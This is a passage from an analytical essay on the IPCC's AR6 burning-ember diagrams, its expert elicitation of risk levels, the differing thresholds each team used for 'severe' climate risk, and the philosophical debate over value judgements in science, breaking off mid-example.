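The IPCC calls these diagrams "burning embers". Each ember is a vertical bar whose colour deepens as the temperature rises, and it usually represents either one risk or one of the five reasons for concern. The first version, in 2001, ran from white through yellow to red. AR5 added purple for very high risk. AR6 defines the levels as follows:

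| Level | Colour | Meaning in AR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Moderate | Yellow | Impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence, also allowing for the other key-risk criteria |
| High | Red | Severe and widespread impacts that are high on one or more of the key-risk criteria |
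| Very high | Purple | A very high risk of severe impacts, with significant irreversibility or persistent hazards, and limited ability to adapt |

These definitions combine the criteria differently at each level. One criterion can be enough for "high" if the impacts are severe and widespread. "Very high" requires severe impacts, a limited ability to adapt, and either irreversibility or persistence. A risk that people could easily adapt to would not qualify as "very high", even if it met many other criteria.

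AR5 defined purple more strictly. According to Zommers and colleagues, all the criteria had to be at very high levels, including irreversibility and the crossing of limits to adaptation. Read literally, that would exclude any unlikely catastrophe. The AR6 wording makes it easier to include one, but it is partly circular because it uses "very high risk" to define very high risk. The looser definition could by itself make purple start at a lower temperature, which complicates comparisons between the two reports. The IPCC attributes the changes to new evidence.

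The step from white to yellow depends mostly on evidence. If a region has too few weather stations or health records for anyone to attribute harm there to climate change, its ember stays white, even if the harm is real. Zommers and colleagues think the attribution requirement, new in AR5, probably helped lower the rated risk from extreme weather at low levels of warming.

The IPCC says that "severe" in the cluster assessments corresponds to high or very high risk but does not align precisely with either, so the word does not match any one colour.

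### How AR6 asked the experts

AR6 used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements where data alone cannot give an answer, to place the colours for the five reasons for concern. The process drew on the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see one another's answers, and revise their own.

Each reason for concern had its own team, drawn mostly from the report's authors. O'Neill and colleagues sent the experts definitions of the criteria and levels, along with tables of findings from the literature. Each expert then worked alone, assuming little or no adaptation, and gave the lowest and highest temperatures at which each change of level might occur. They also gave a best estimate, which they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, and stated their confidence and reasons.

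The organisers removed the names and sent the answers back to the team, which then met online, without anonymity, to agree on final figures. The organisers asked each expert to act as a "rational impartial observer" who weighs all the opinions fairly rather than just defending their own. Where a reason for concern covered several kinds of risk, experts could answer for only those they knew, and the group decided in discussion how to combine them.

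The table gives the agreed ranges in degrees of warming since 1850–1900, with the best estimate in brackets.

| Reason for concern | Moderate to high | High to very high | Confidence in the change to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.7–1.2 (0.9) | 1.2–2.0 (1.5) | High |
| Extreme weather | 1.0–1.5 (1.2) | 1.8–2.5 (2.0) | Medium |
| Distribution of impacts | 1.5–2.0 (1.8) | 2.0–3.5 (3.0) | Medium |
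| Global total of impacts | 1.5–2.5 (2.0) | 2.5–4.5 (2.7–3.7) | Medium |
| Large-scale singular events | 1.5–2.5 (2.0) | 2.5–4.0 (none) | Low |

Two of the teams did not produce a single best estimate for the change to "very high". For the global total of impacts, the experts gave a range 1°C wide, and the authors entered 3.2°C so that the software could draw the ember. For large-scale singular events, such as the loss of an ice sheet, the team gave no best estimate. The colours still shade smoothly into purple, so readers have to check the supplementary tables to learn that these estimates are missing.

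Authors who had not taken part then reviewed the results and changed none of the temperatures. The facilitators were less separate from the teams than these reviewers were. Zommers and colleagues had recommended a moderator who was neither an author of the chapter nor a participant. Rachel Warren, one of AR6's three facilitators, was an author of the chapter, and O'Neill and colleagues list her with three of the five teams, including one she led. The list doesn't separate the experts who gave answers from the facilitators who advised them, so it is unclear whether she gave any answers herself.

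### Whether other experts would agree

The most direct test would be to have two panels assess the same literature independently and compare their answers. Neither Zommers and colleagues nor Marbaix and colleagues report such a test, but there is some indirect evidence.

For the IPCC's 2019 special report on land, eight authors from different disciplines and regions worked from a shared database of more than 300 articles. They first agreed what each risk level would mean. A risk was moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land. They then made two rounds of anonymous estimates and held a discussion. On the stability of food supplies, their estimates moved closer together between the two rounds for the changes to "moderate" and to "very high", but hardly moved for the change from "moderate" to "high".

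Zommers and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign of growing consensus. The experts may have learned from one another's evidence, but people also tend to drift towards the middle of a group, even when answers are anonymous. The experts could also agree more easily by widening the range. They had to compromise between a narrow range, which is more useful to governments, and a wide one, in which they could have more confidence.

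Successive reports offer another comparison, because the authors change. Only two of the AR4 chapter's 19 authors had worked on its 2001 predecessor. The midpoint between moderate and high risk, averaged over the reasons for concern, fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 report to 1.5°C in an update that drew on AR4. Zommers and colleagues attribute most such changes to better science and a larger literature, but say a full explanation would need further analysis. Because the authors and the evidence changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed. A rating can also shift after staying nearly the same across reports. The threshold for high risk to unique and threatened systems was about 1.6°C in AR5 and 1.5°C in a 2018 special report, but AR6's experts put it at 0.9°C.

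Marbaix and colleagues came closest to a replication. They combined 121 embers for individual risks from AR6 and its three special reports, leaving out the reasons for concern and any ratings that assumed high adaptation. The typical regional risk went from moderate to high between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and the typical global risk between 1.5°C and 2.3°C. The elicitation teams had placed this transition at 1.5–2.0°C for the distribution of impacts and 1.5–2.5°C for their global total.

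Marbaix and colleagues think part of this close match may be due to chance. The two sets of ratings were also only partly independent, since the elicitation teams included people who had written other chapters and had seen summaries of those chapters' findings. Still, such a close match would be surprising if ratings varied wildly between groups.

Some chapters did not reach a rating. The Central and South America team drew embers for its second draft but removed them from the final version, telling reviewers that the elicitation method had been difficult to carry out. The paper on mountains has no embers because its team decided there was too little evidence to draw any. The chapters on Asia and small islands also have none, so the regional embers cover only about half of the world, and the gaps include some of the places most vulnerable to climate change.

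## What each author team counted as severe

The eight AR6 assessment teams used the same criteria, but each wrote its own definition of "severe". Their definitions range from 1,000 deaths in battle to the loss of a way of life. The IPCC acknowledges that its conclusions about severity, and its confidence in them, depend on these definitions.

### The eight clusters

The eight representative key risks cover much of the same ground as AR5's list of eight, but several are broader and one is new.

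| AR6 cluster | What it covers | Relation to the AR5 list |
|---|---|---|
| Low-lying coasts | People, ecosystems and infrastructure on land less than 10 metres above the sea | Contains the risk to coasts and small islands |
| Land and ocean ecosystems | Changes in how ecosystems work, and loss of species | Falls within the two ecosystem risks, one marine and one on land |
| Critical infrastructure | Breakdown of power, water, transport, communications, health care and emergency services | Overlaps with the risk of systemic breakdown in extreme weather |
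| Living standards | Economic output, poverty and livelihoods | Broader version of the risk from inland flooding in cities |
| Human health | Deaths and illness from heat, insect-borne disease and waterborne disease | Broader version of the risk from extreme heat |
| Food security | Hunger and lack of nutrients | Overlaps with the risk to food systems |
| Water security | Scarcity, floods and droughts, and cultural uses of water | Unclear |
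| Peace and human mobility | Armed conflict, forced movement and being unable to move | New |

The IPCC links the water cluster to AR5's fourth risk, which is about extreme heat, so the relation between them is unclear. This is probably a numbering error. The sixth risk that Oppenheimer and colleagues listed, the loss of rural income when farmers and herders lack water, is the only one of their eight with no counterpart in AR6's table.

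Conflict was new to the list, but Oppenheimer and colleagues had already discussed it as an "emergent" risk. Such a risk arises from interactions in a complex system, and researchers may not yet understand it well enough to call it key.

### The thresholds

Most teams split their cluster into two or three risks and defined severity separately for each.

| Risk | What the team counted as severe | Benchmark |
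|---|---|---|
| Low-lying coasts | Irreversible, long-term loss of land, vital ecosystem services, livelihoods, well-being or culture | None |
| Ecosystems | Any of several changes, such as the loss of a tenth of species or the death of more than half of a population | None stated |
| Infrastructure: direct damage | Damage and maintenance costs several times the current level | Current costs |
| Infrastructure: knock-on harm | Disrupted lives for a much larger share of people, and much less economic growth | Past levels of harm |
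| Economic output | Persistent yearly losses that match or exceed those of the worst recessions | Recession of 2008–2009 and pandemic of 2020 |
| Poverty | Tens to hundreds of millions more poor people worldwide, or any rise above today's number in a country or locality | Food price shock of 2007 and pandemic of 2020 |
| Livelihoods | Disruption for tens to hundreds of millions more people | None stated |
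| Health | A sustained rise of more than about 2–4 deaths per 10,000 people a year | Traffic deaths (1.6) and COVID-19 (4) |
| Hunger | Tens to hundreds of millions more undernourished people | None stated |
| Water scarcity | A billion more people in chronic scarcity | 1.6 billion today |
| Floods | More than 100 million people affected | About 50 million a year today |
| Cultural uses of water | Permanent loss of key parts of a traditional way of life | Set locally |
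| Peace | At least 1,000 excess battle deaths in a country in a year, or conflict that spreads harm more widely | Conventional definition of war |
| Mobility | A large share of a population forced to move, or unable to | Normal local movement |

"Chronic" scarcity means less than 1,000 cubic metres of renewable fresh water per person per year, or about 2,700 litres a day. That amount has to cover farming and industry as well as drinking and washing.

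Some of these definitions are loose. A country meets the poverty definition if climate change adds even a few people to today's number of poor. The ecosystem definition applies "from a local to global scale", so a planet that lost a tenth of its species would qualify, and a pond that lost 4 of its 40 species could too. "Tens to hundreds of millions" has no exact lower limit. The food team cites one projection of 24 million more undernourished people by 2050 and another of up to 183 million, and both fit that range.

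The teams also used the criteria differently. The health team used magnitude alone. The water scarcity team also considered whether shortages could grow faster than governments could build dams and pipelines. The food team named magnitude, likelihood, timing and ability to respond, but used the number of undernourished people as a proxy for all four.

### Where the teams set no number

The coastal team declined to set a global threshold for severity because communities differ in the losses they will tolerate and in when they run out of ways to adapt. For example, losing one square kilometre hardly matters to a continent, but it could be most of an inhabited island. The team reported many figures it could have used, including the roughly 28,000 square kilometres of land that coasts have lost since the 1980s and the 100 airports that would be below mean sea level in 2100 with 2°C of warming.

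Mobility was difficult to judge because moving can be a harm or a way to escape one. One study projects that 51 million people across South Asia, Latin America and Africa would move within their own countries by 2050, and that higher emissions would raise the number to 118 million. The IPCC points out that most of them would be migrants who also had other reasons to go, not people forced out. A threshold of, say, 100 million migrants would count a farmer's daughter who takes a better job in the city but miss a family too poor to leave a village that keeps flooding.

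The water team set numerical thresholds for scarcity and floods but left severe cultural loss to be defined locally. Its example was sea ice, which Inuit communities travel on and which is part of their sense of freedom. Losing it might affect only a few thousand people, too few to show up in any global count, but the loss could be nearly total for them.

The infrastructure team defined severe impacts only as costs exceeding "multiple times the current levels". It didn't explain why it left the multiple open, though it described the research as thin, especially for poorer countries. In one European projection under medium warming, annual climate damage to infrastructure rises tenfold by the 2080s, from €3.4 billion. A tenfold rise would exceed almost any multiple the team could have chosen, but a threefold rise might not count as severe.

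A definition without a number can cover harms that a count would miss, but if two experts disagree about whether a coast has reached the severe level, they have no measurement to settle it. The coastal team thought risks were already severe in some places, but rated both the evidence and the agreement for this as medium.

### What the health threshold means in deaths

The health team used the crude mortality rate, which is the number of deaths divided by the whole population, with no adjustment for age. For a world of 8 billion people, the threshold works out as

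0.0002 × 8 billion = 1.6 million extra deaths a year

0.0004 × 8 billion = 3.2 million extra deaths a year

O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues give more precise figures for the benchmarks in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*. Traffic accidents killed about 1.2 million people in 2019, or 1.56 per 10,000, and COVID-19 killed 3.81 per 10,000, according to the figures available in April 2021. The traffic death rate is therefore slightly below the threshold that the team used it to justify. Deaths from all causes were 73 per 10,000, so a severe impact would raise the world's death rate by roughly 3 to 5 per cent.

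Heat could do this. In the high-warming projection that the IPCC cites, heat adds 7 deaths per 10,000 people a year by 2100 even with adaptation, which would be 5.6 million deaths a year at today's population.

The team applied the same rate to smaller groups, and this changes its meaning considerably. About 185,000 African children under the age of one died of diarrhoea in 2019, or 53 per 10,000. The IPCC concludes that a rise of only 5 per cent would be severe:

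0.05 × 185,188 = about 9,260 more deaths a year

That is less than 1 per cent of the 1.6 million deaths that the threshold requires worldwide. The rise is also plausible, since studies associate each degree of warming with about 7 per cent more cases of diarrhoea.

The chapter gives the resulting increase as 2.0 per 10,000, but 5 per cent of 53 is 2.65. An increase of 2.0 would be a rise of just under 4 per cent, or about 7,000 deaths. Both figures reach the lower end of the threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

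The choice of age group might affect whether the increase meets the threshold. The IPCC cites a projected increase in diarrhoeal deaths by 2030 of 0.56 per 10,000 for all children under 15 in sub-Saharan Africa, well below the threshold. The two figures rest on different assumptions, because the one for infants holds today's death rate constant although health in the region is improving. But older children also die of diarrhoea far less often than infants, so including them lowers the average.

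Infants should be looked at separately because a global average would hide their deaths. Spread over 8 billion people, 9,260 deaths come to about 0.01 per 10,000. But an assessor who may choose the group can make many harms count as severe by choosing a small enough one. In the imaginary coastal town of 10,000 people, two to four extra deaths a year would be enough. If the town's death rate matched the world's, about 73 residents would die in an ordinary year, and chance would often move that number by eight or nine, so nobody could tell from the town's records whether it had crossed the threshold.

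### A thousand battle deaths

The peace team instead used the same fixed number for every country, whatever its size. The table shows that threshold as a rate, alongside the number of deaths that the health threshold would require.

| Population of the country | 1,000 battle deaths as a rate per 10,000 | Deaths needed at 2–4 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 20–40 |
| 10 million | 1 | 2,000–4,000 |
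| 1.4 billion | 0.007 | 280,000–560,000 |

Because the peace team's threshold for battle deaths doesn't adjust for population, a war in a country of 1.4 billion would count as severe at a death rate nearly 300 times lower than the health team required. On an island of 100,000 people, 900 battle deaths would amount to almost 1 in 100 residents but still fall below the threshold. The peace team could still call that conflict severe, because its definition also covers wars that damage other aspects of well-being or make people more vulnerable to other risks.

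War also does harm beyond battle deaths. The IPCC notes that armed conflict routinely destroys property, drives people from their homes and threatens their health and food supply. A thousand battle deaths may therefore indicate a much larger total toll than a thousand deaths from heat. This weakens the comparison, but nobody has shown that the hidden toll of a small war in a very large country approaches 280,000 deaths.

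### What "severe" can and cannot compare

The thresholds differ even where two teams considered the same kind of harm, so the same deaths can support a finding of severe risk in one cluster and fall below the threshold in another. The food team cites an estimate that changes in diet and food supply would cause about 54 deaths per million people at roughly 2°C of warming in 2050. That is about a quarter of the health team's lower threshold of 2 per 10,000, or 200 per million. The estimate ranges from 67 to 231 per million among the countries of South and East Asia where most of these deaths would occur, so only the worst affected would pass that threshold.

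The teams also measured from different starting points. A recession makes people poorer than they were the year before, whereas the climate losses in the economic assessment are shortfalls from what output would otherwise have been. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for 80 years becomes nearly five times as large, and a 10 per cent loss from climate change would still leave it about 4.4 times as large as at the start. But climate losses can last longer than a recession, and a loss of 10 per cent every year for 20 years adds up to two full years of output.

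The choice of benchmark matters here too. The IPCC puts the fall in global output at about 5 per cent in 2008–2009 and 3 per cent in 2020. Some studies project losses of 10–23 per cent by 2100 at about 4°C of warming, but others, with different methods or milder assumptions, find 1–8 per cent. The higher estimates exceed the falls in both recessions, while the lower range includes losses smaller than either fall and losses larger than both. The depression of the 1930s was deeper than either recession, so a team that took "worst" literally would have set a higher threshold.

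If the benchmark is based on present conditions, a hazard that already affects many people must affect many more to count as severe. The water team counted a billion more people in chronic scarcity as severe partly because this was comparable to the 1.6 billion already affected. Floods now affect about 50 million people a year, so another 50 million would be enough.

"Severe" does not imply any particular probability, and a risk can be severe even when experts think the severe outcome will probably not happen. Experts in one survey judged, on average, that there was a 26 per cent chance that 4°C of warming would have severe and widespread effects on armed conflict if other conditions stayed as they are. The IPCC took this to suggest, with low confidence, that such warming would produce severe risks to peace. For water scarcity at 2°C, by contrast, most of the projected range, from 800 million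 to 3 billion more people, is above the threshold.

The "severe" label is useful for comparing different futures for the same risk. Floods would affect between 50 and 150 million people a year at 2°C of warming and between 110 and 330 million at 4°C, assuming today's population and no further adaptation. Only part of the first range exceeds the threshold of 100 million, but all of the second does. That comparison is informative even if 100 million wasn't the best threshold. We can conclude much less from the fact that floods and wars can both be "severe". If the thresholds marked equal amounts of harm, one death from heat or disease would be as bad as roughly 300 to 600 people falling into chronic water scarcity, and no team proposed that equivalence.

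### The case for separate conventions

The best defence of the thresholds is that each team used measures that specialists in its field already understood. Conflict researchers count battle deaths, hydrologists measure cubic metres of water per person, and public health researchers count deaths per head. Converting hundreds of studies into a new common unit would probably have introduced large errors, and specialists would have found the results harder to check.

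Researchers had also agreed on the cut-off for war. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) defines full-scale civil war in the same way, as a conflict with more than 1,000 battle-related deaths, but it sets the minimum for a "civil conflict" at 25. The peace team therefore had to decide which of these two conventional thresholds better matched the word "severe". Researchers use such thresholds to sort conflicts into categories, which don't necessarily measure how bad a conflict is.

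The defence is weaker for the other numbers, because convention explains most of the units but only some of the cut-offs. The limit of 1,000 cubic metres was a recognised standard, but the water team chose the extra billion people itself. The crude mortality rate is also standard, but the range of 2–4 came from the health team's decision to compare climate change with traffic and COVID-19. If the team had instead used cancer, which kills about 13 people per 10,000 each year, even the highest projection for heat would have fallen short.

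### How the synthesis figure works

The IPCC combined the eight assessments in one figure, which shows the combinations of conditions under which risks would become severe by the end of the century. Each combination has three coloured circles, one for warming, one for exposure and vulnerability, and one for adaptation. Black dots show the level of confidence. One star marks a combination that applies widely, even globally, and two stars mark one that applies only to particular places, sectors or groups.

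The warming levels come from standard emissions scenarios. "Low" covers 0.9–2.3°C at the end of the century, "medium" 1.8–3.6°C and "high" 3.0–6.2°C. The ranges overlap because climate models respond differently to the same emissions, so 2°C of warming could count as low or medium. The warming levels are the only ones defined the same way in every cluster.

The following combinations come from the table that O’Neill and colleagues published as background to the figure.

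| Risk | Warming | Exposure and vulnerability | Adaptation | Confidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-lying coasts in general | High | High | Not fully assessed | Medium | Broad |
| Arctic and reef-dependent coasts | Low | High | High | High | Specific |
| Mass deaths within species | Low | High | Low | High | Broad |
| Direct damage to infrastructure | High | Medium | Low | High | Broad |
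| Global economic output | High | Not fully assessed | Low | Medium | Broad |
| Global poverty | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Broad |
| Undernourishment | High | High | Low | High | Broad |
| Water scarcity | Low | Medium | High | High | Broad |
| Armed conflict | High | High | Low | Low | Broad |
| People unable to move | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Specific |

According to the row on global poverty, for example, medium warming would make the risk severe if people were highly vulnerable and adapted no faster than they do today.

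### What the figure found

Warming alone rarely makes a risk severe. Of the 29 combinations of conditions in the background table, 22 have high exposure and vulnerability and 21 have low adaptation, but only 12 have high warming.

The pattern is clearest for local risks. Ten of the combinations apply to specific places or groups, and all ten involve high vulnerability, low adaptation or both. Only two of them require high warming (economic losses in developing countries, and insect-borne disease among children and in sensitive regions), compared with 10 of the 19 broader combinations. A poor fishing community can therefore be in severe danger even if warming stays low, whereas a severe loss of global output would probably take much more warming.

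These counts cover the combinations that the teams chose to record, and the IPCC does not present them as a complete list. The ecosystem team recorded five, for example, and the infrastructure team two. The health team looked mainly at people who are already highly vulnerable, because it found that the literature on other people was inadequate or did not support severe outcomes. High vulnerability is therefore prominent partly because of where the teams looked.

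Other research supports the finding more directly by holding the climate constant and varying society. In studies the IPCC cites, moving from a highly vulnerable future to a less vulnerable one cuts the effect of climate change on global poverty by a factor of about ten, and cuts deaths and economic losses from flooding by 69–96 per cent. Armed conflict about doubles this century in the more vulnerable future and halves in the less vulnerable one.

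The IPCC found that rich societies, like poor ones, could be vulnerable to severe risks, for instance if they keep building homes and vital infrastructure on exposed coasts. Most teams expected severe risks by the end of the century, but some thought these could occur at 1.5°C or 2°C of warming, possibly well before 2050.

AR6's finding that even high adaptation may not prevent severe harm is well supported for some coral islands, where sediment supply is declining and flooding is increasing. It is less well supported for water scarcity, where the supporting passage is about governments failing to build dams and pipelines in time. That is a reason to doubt that adaptation will happen, but it doesn't show that adaptation would fail if it did. The "medium" vulnerability rating in the water scarcity row is a default, because the studies had not measured vulnerability.

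A few entries also differ from the chapter. O'Neill and colleagues list high confidence for severe heat mortality, while the chapter lists medium. They list medium warming for local infrastructure damage, although the sentence they quote in support refers to low warming. The background table describes several severe ecosystem changes as projected below 4°C, while the chapter describes them as observed or projected below 2°C. The table also defines water scarcity as severe when it affects more than a billion people in total, instead of a billion additional people. The world has already passed that total. Some of these differences are probably left over from earlier drafts, and it is worth checking the chapter's wording before using the figure.

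### Work since 2022

Several AR6 authors have since developed the assessments in a journal special issue. *An editorial to the Special Issue on “Severe Climate Risks”* (Magnan, O'Neill and Garschagen, 2024) traces the issue back to the work on key risks. The articles mostly refine the definitions. No second team independently set the thresholds for any of the articles described here.

*Severe climate change risks to food security and nutrition* (Mirzabaev, Bezner Kerr and colleagues, 2023) sets the magnitude threshold at "millions" of people whose lives or livelihoods are in danger from acute food insecurity or malnutrition. AR6 had required tens to hundreds of millions, but it counted everyone who was undernourished, including people in less danger.

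Mirzabaev and colleagues relate their definition to an international scale for classifying hunger. At the time, the scale classified 112.3 million people as in crisis, 32.3 million as in an emergency and 200,000 as in catastrophe, where people starve even after trying every way to cope. They could have used the scale to set a more exact threshold, such as a given number of additional people in an emergency or worse, but they did not choose one. Their definition is also stricter in another respect, because it requires a risk to meet every criterion, which AR6 did not. The harm must be highly likely, widespread, persistent, able to spread beyond the food system, and hard to prevent or fully respond to.

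Gilmore, Wrathall and colleagues (2024), in *Defining severe risks related to mobility from climate change*, start from whether a place remains habitable. They consider it uninhabitable when the physical environment becomes unsuitable and residents lose control over their own choices. They then judge severity by the potential for human suffering, whether people have to flee, resettle as a community or stay against their will. This deals with AR6's problem that movement can be good or bad, because a person who leaves freely for a better job doesn't count. However, suffering is harder to measure than the number of migrants.

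Buhaug, Benjaminsen and colleagues (2023), in *Climate-driven risks to peace over the 21st century*, accept that deciding when a risk to peace is severe requires considering perceptions, values and social scale. A figure of 1,000 deaths per country is easy to apply because it doesn't account for any of these, but it also leaves out much of what people fear about a war.

The warming levels have become more precise for some hazards. In *The hazard components of representative key risks. The physical climate perspective*, Tebaldi, Aðalgeirsdóttir and colleagues (2023) observed that the articles on individual clusters often described warming only as low, medium or high. They found strong numerical relationships between global warming and regional temperatures, some heat and rain extremes, permafrost thaw and northern snow cover. They could describe the link only in words for tropical cyclones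 and fire weather, and the uncertainty remained large for ice sheets. A future team could therefore state fairly precisely how much warming would cause a given increase in dangerous heat, but it would still have to decide how many deaths from that heat count as severe.

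## Where value judgements enter, and who should make them

AR6's health team compared deaths from climate change with traffic deaths instead of cancer deaths, and that choice implied a view of how many deaths are too many. The IPCC accepts that value judgements play a part in identifying key risks, but it has been less clear about which steps involve them and who should make them.

### What the IPCC says about values

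The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) accepts that even choosing between largely factual criteria involves value judgements. Suppose a drought would affect 2 million people for one year, and repeated floods would affect 20,000 people for 40 years. These figures are factual, but an assessor who ranks the drought first because it affects more people has judged that the number of people affected matters more than the duration.

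In AR5, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that key risks "embody a normative component" because societies may rank the same losses differently. In a set of frequently asked questions, they answered "No" when asked whether science can determine how much warming is unacceptable. Scientists can estimate the cost of stronger cyclones or how much land a higher sea would cover. How much those losses matter depends on the affected community's values, and is harder to judge when people die or the harm falls on future generations.

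The authors had to apply this view in spring 2013, when experts and governments commented on the IPCC's *WGII AR5 Chapter 19 Second-Order Draft*. The draft quoted the Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 political agreement, on "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the UK's Met Office, objected that this was a political view, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable. The authors moved the matter to the frequently asked questions, where they called the scientists' opinion "just one valuable perspective".

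They also deleted the phrase "prohibitively expensive" after Betts said it looked like a value judgement. When China asked them to add that adaptation was "very necessary", they refused because the statement would prescribe policy.

The authors could delete "prohibitively expensive" and keep the chapter's structure, but "severe" was harder to deal with because the whole search for key risks depends on it. Timothy Carter of the Finnish Environment Institute pointed out that the draft's definition of a key impact depended on the word, which authors presumably define subjectively, and he wanted the definition to acknowledge the role of judgement. The authors agreed that the point was important but preferred to cover it in their discussion of the criteria.

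In AR6, the IPCC left judgements of importance to others and made its findings about severity conditional on each team's definition.

### Judging importance indirectly

The AR6 authors arguably could not avoid judging importance, at least indirectly. To call an impact severe, they needed a metric, a scale and a cut-off, and choosing these depends on what matters.

The claim that a cut-off is needed is slightly too strong, since the coastal team set no number. But the team still had to decide which losses to include and how long they had to last. A verbal definition also separates severe harms from lesser ones, though less sharply than a number would.

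The following table applies three definitions of "severe" to invented projections for three places, to test the claim that these choices depend on what matters.

| Place | Projected harm | Severe means more than 100 deaths a year | Severe means more than 2 deaths per 10,000 a year | Severe means a whole community must leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of 5 million | 500 deaths a year | Severe | Not severe | Not severe |
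| Farming district of 100,000 | 30 deaths a year | Not severe | Severe | Not severe |
| Island of 2,000 | No deaths, but everyone must leave | Not severe | Not severe | Severe |

Each definition picks out a different place from the same projections. The first gives every death equal weight wherever it occurs. The second gives more weight to a death in a small population, and the third gives weight to something that a count of deaths leaves out. An assessor with complete knowledge of the future climate would still have to choose among them.

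A similar choice came up in the review of AR5. Francis Zwiers, a Canadian climate scientist, presumed that the authors should measure economic loss relative to the size of the economy. They replied that either absolute or relative losses could be used, depending on the focus of the assessment. The choice can change which loss ranks as larger. A $2 billion loss in a $20 trillion economy is 0.01 per cent of a year's output. A $200 million loss in a $400 million island economy is a tenth as large in dollars but amounts to half of a year's output.

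The authors took a clearer position on nature. The United States asked whether the chapter covered the protection of nature for its own sake, and Germany asked about environmental losses that have no effect on people. The authors replied that such losses were not key risks unless people valued what was lost, which could include valuing a species simply because it exists. The published definition of risk refers to "something of value" and drops the word "human", which was in the draft. But the authors still took an ethical position in their replies. Someone who believes that an animal's suffering matters even if no person cares about it would not limit key risks to losses that people value.

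A defender of AR6 could answer that a team can follow its field's convention and count battle deaths without believing that battle deaths matter most. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, similarly questions whether every open choice expresses a value. If a scientist chooses by rolling a die, it is not obvious which values the scientist has adopted.

This answer shows that a threshold need not reveal what its authors care about, but the threshold is still not neutral, because the choice affects which harms governments hear about. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose argument Betz reconstructs, holds that when a decision has serious consequences for society and the evidence does not settle it, the people making it have a responsibility to think about it morally. On her view, rolling a die or following a convention would neglect that responsibility.

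AR6's definitions also make it hard to separate severity from importance. AR6 defines both importance and key risks by their relevance to dangerous interference, so a team that finds a risk potentially severe has also found it important.

This argument shows that the teams judged which features of a harm matter and how much harm is enough to be severe, but not that they ranked the harms against one another. The peace team never had to judge whether a thousand battle deaths are worse than the loss of a coral reef, and no one else in AR6 made that judgement. The authors' statement that they made no judgements about importance is reasonable if they mean that they did not rank the harms, but too strong if they mean that their values played no part.

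### Findings that begin with "if"

The best defence of AR6 is that its authors did not have to endorse the values in their definitions. Their findings have the form "if *severe* means X, the impact becomes severe under conditions Y". Betz argues that scientists do not assert a value assumption when they put it after the "if". Similarly, a vegetarian can tell a friend where to go "if you want a tender steak" without approving of eating steak.

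The health assessment shows how readers can accept a team's facts while applying their own values. Its lower threshold for a severe impact was 2 extra deaths per 10,000 people a year, and one projection for heat under high warming was 7. A reader who thinks that only 10 or more would be severe can accept the projection and reject the label.

Readers can replace a team's cut-off for severity with their own only if the team states it. The infrastructure team did not say what multiple of current costs it would count as severe, so readers have to go back to the studies to find out how large the damage might be.

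The condition can also get lost when someone repeats the finding. The IPCC writes, with high confidence, that even 1.5–2°C of warming will lead to severe risks in some Arctic communities and some that rely on coral reefs. It defines "severe" in the paragraph before. If an official copies only the finding into a briefing, readers will probably assume that "high confidence" covers the value judgement that the loss is severe, as well as the forecast that it will happen.

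The Copenhagen Accord contains the same kind of mistake. Scientists could say what was likely to happen at 2°C, and that the world should stay below it if people found those effects unacceptable. The governments left out the condition and called the limit a scientific view. Stating such a condition in a chapter therefore does little to prevent this mistake unless the authors repeat it in the sentences others are likely to quote.

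A conditional finding is also of little use to someone who cares about a harm that nobody assessed. A herding community might want to know when changing seasons would end its yearly migration. If the available studies cover only deaths and income, the community has no finding to apply its own standard to. Values may guide the choice of research questions without affecting the truth of the answers, as Betz would say, but the community still goes without an answer because someone else's priorities decided what to study.

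Finally, the word "severe" is itself a difficulty. Philosophers call a word such as "cruel" a "thick concept" because it describes and evaluates something at the same time. Some argue that such words make it impossible to separate facts from values in science. Betz sets this objection aside and answers a different one, so his defence does not show that scientists can use "severe" neutrally.

Germany made a similar complaint about the word "hazard" in AR5, asking the authors to replace it with "climate change signals" because "hazard" implies a normative judgement. The authors kept "hazard" as a standard term and said the alternative had no clear meaning in relation to impacts.

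Teams could replace "severe" more easily, by writing "more than 2 extra deaths per 10,000 people" instead. The finding would then be more neutral, but it would no longer identify a key risk, because someone would still have to judge that this number of deaths was grave enough to be relevant to Article 2.

### The cost of a mistake

Even with a neutral definition, a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough to report a finding. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that this decision involves values. Rudner was not satisfied with easier arguments, such as that scientists have personal biases or use their values to choose what to study. His opponents could reply that bias is a failure to be a good scientist, and that choosing a problem comes before the science begins.

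Rudner argued instead from the fact that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

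AR5 made such a decision when it left out some potential risks that did not reach at least medium confidence. Omitting a real threat might leave people unprepared, while including a false one might divert money from other ways of helping them. Requiring at least medium confidence makes the second mistake less likely but the first more likely, and climate science cannot determine which would be worse.

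Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that a single hypothesis can be relevant to many decisions. If a vaccine may contain live polio virus, the harm done by wrongly calling it safe depends on whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to monkeys, and the scientist cannot learn which from the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe.

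The coastal town can illustrate Jeffrey's point. Suppose scientists put the chance of a dangerous surge in the next 20 years at 10 per cent. The council can spend $1 million on shelters that would prevent harm it values at $50 million. A campsite owner can spend $20,000 moving huts that would otherwise suffer $100,000 of damage. Their expected losses if they do nothing are:

Council: 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million

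Campsite owner: 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000

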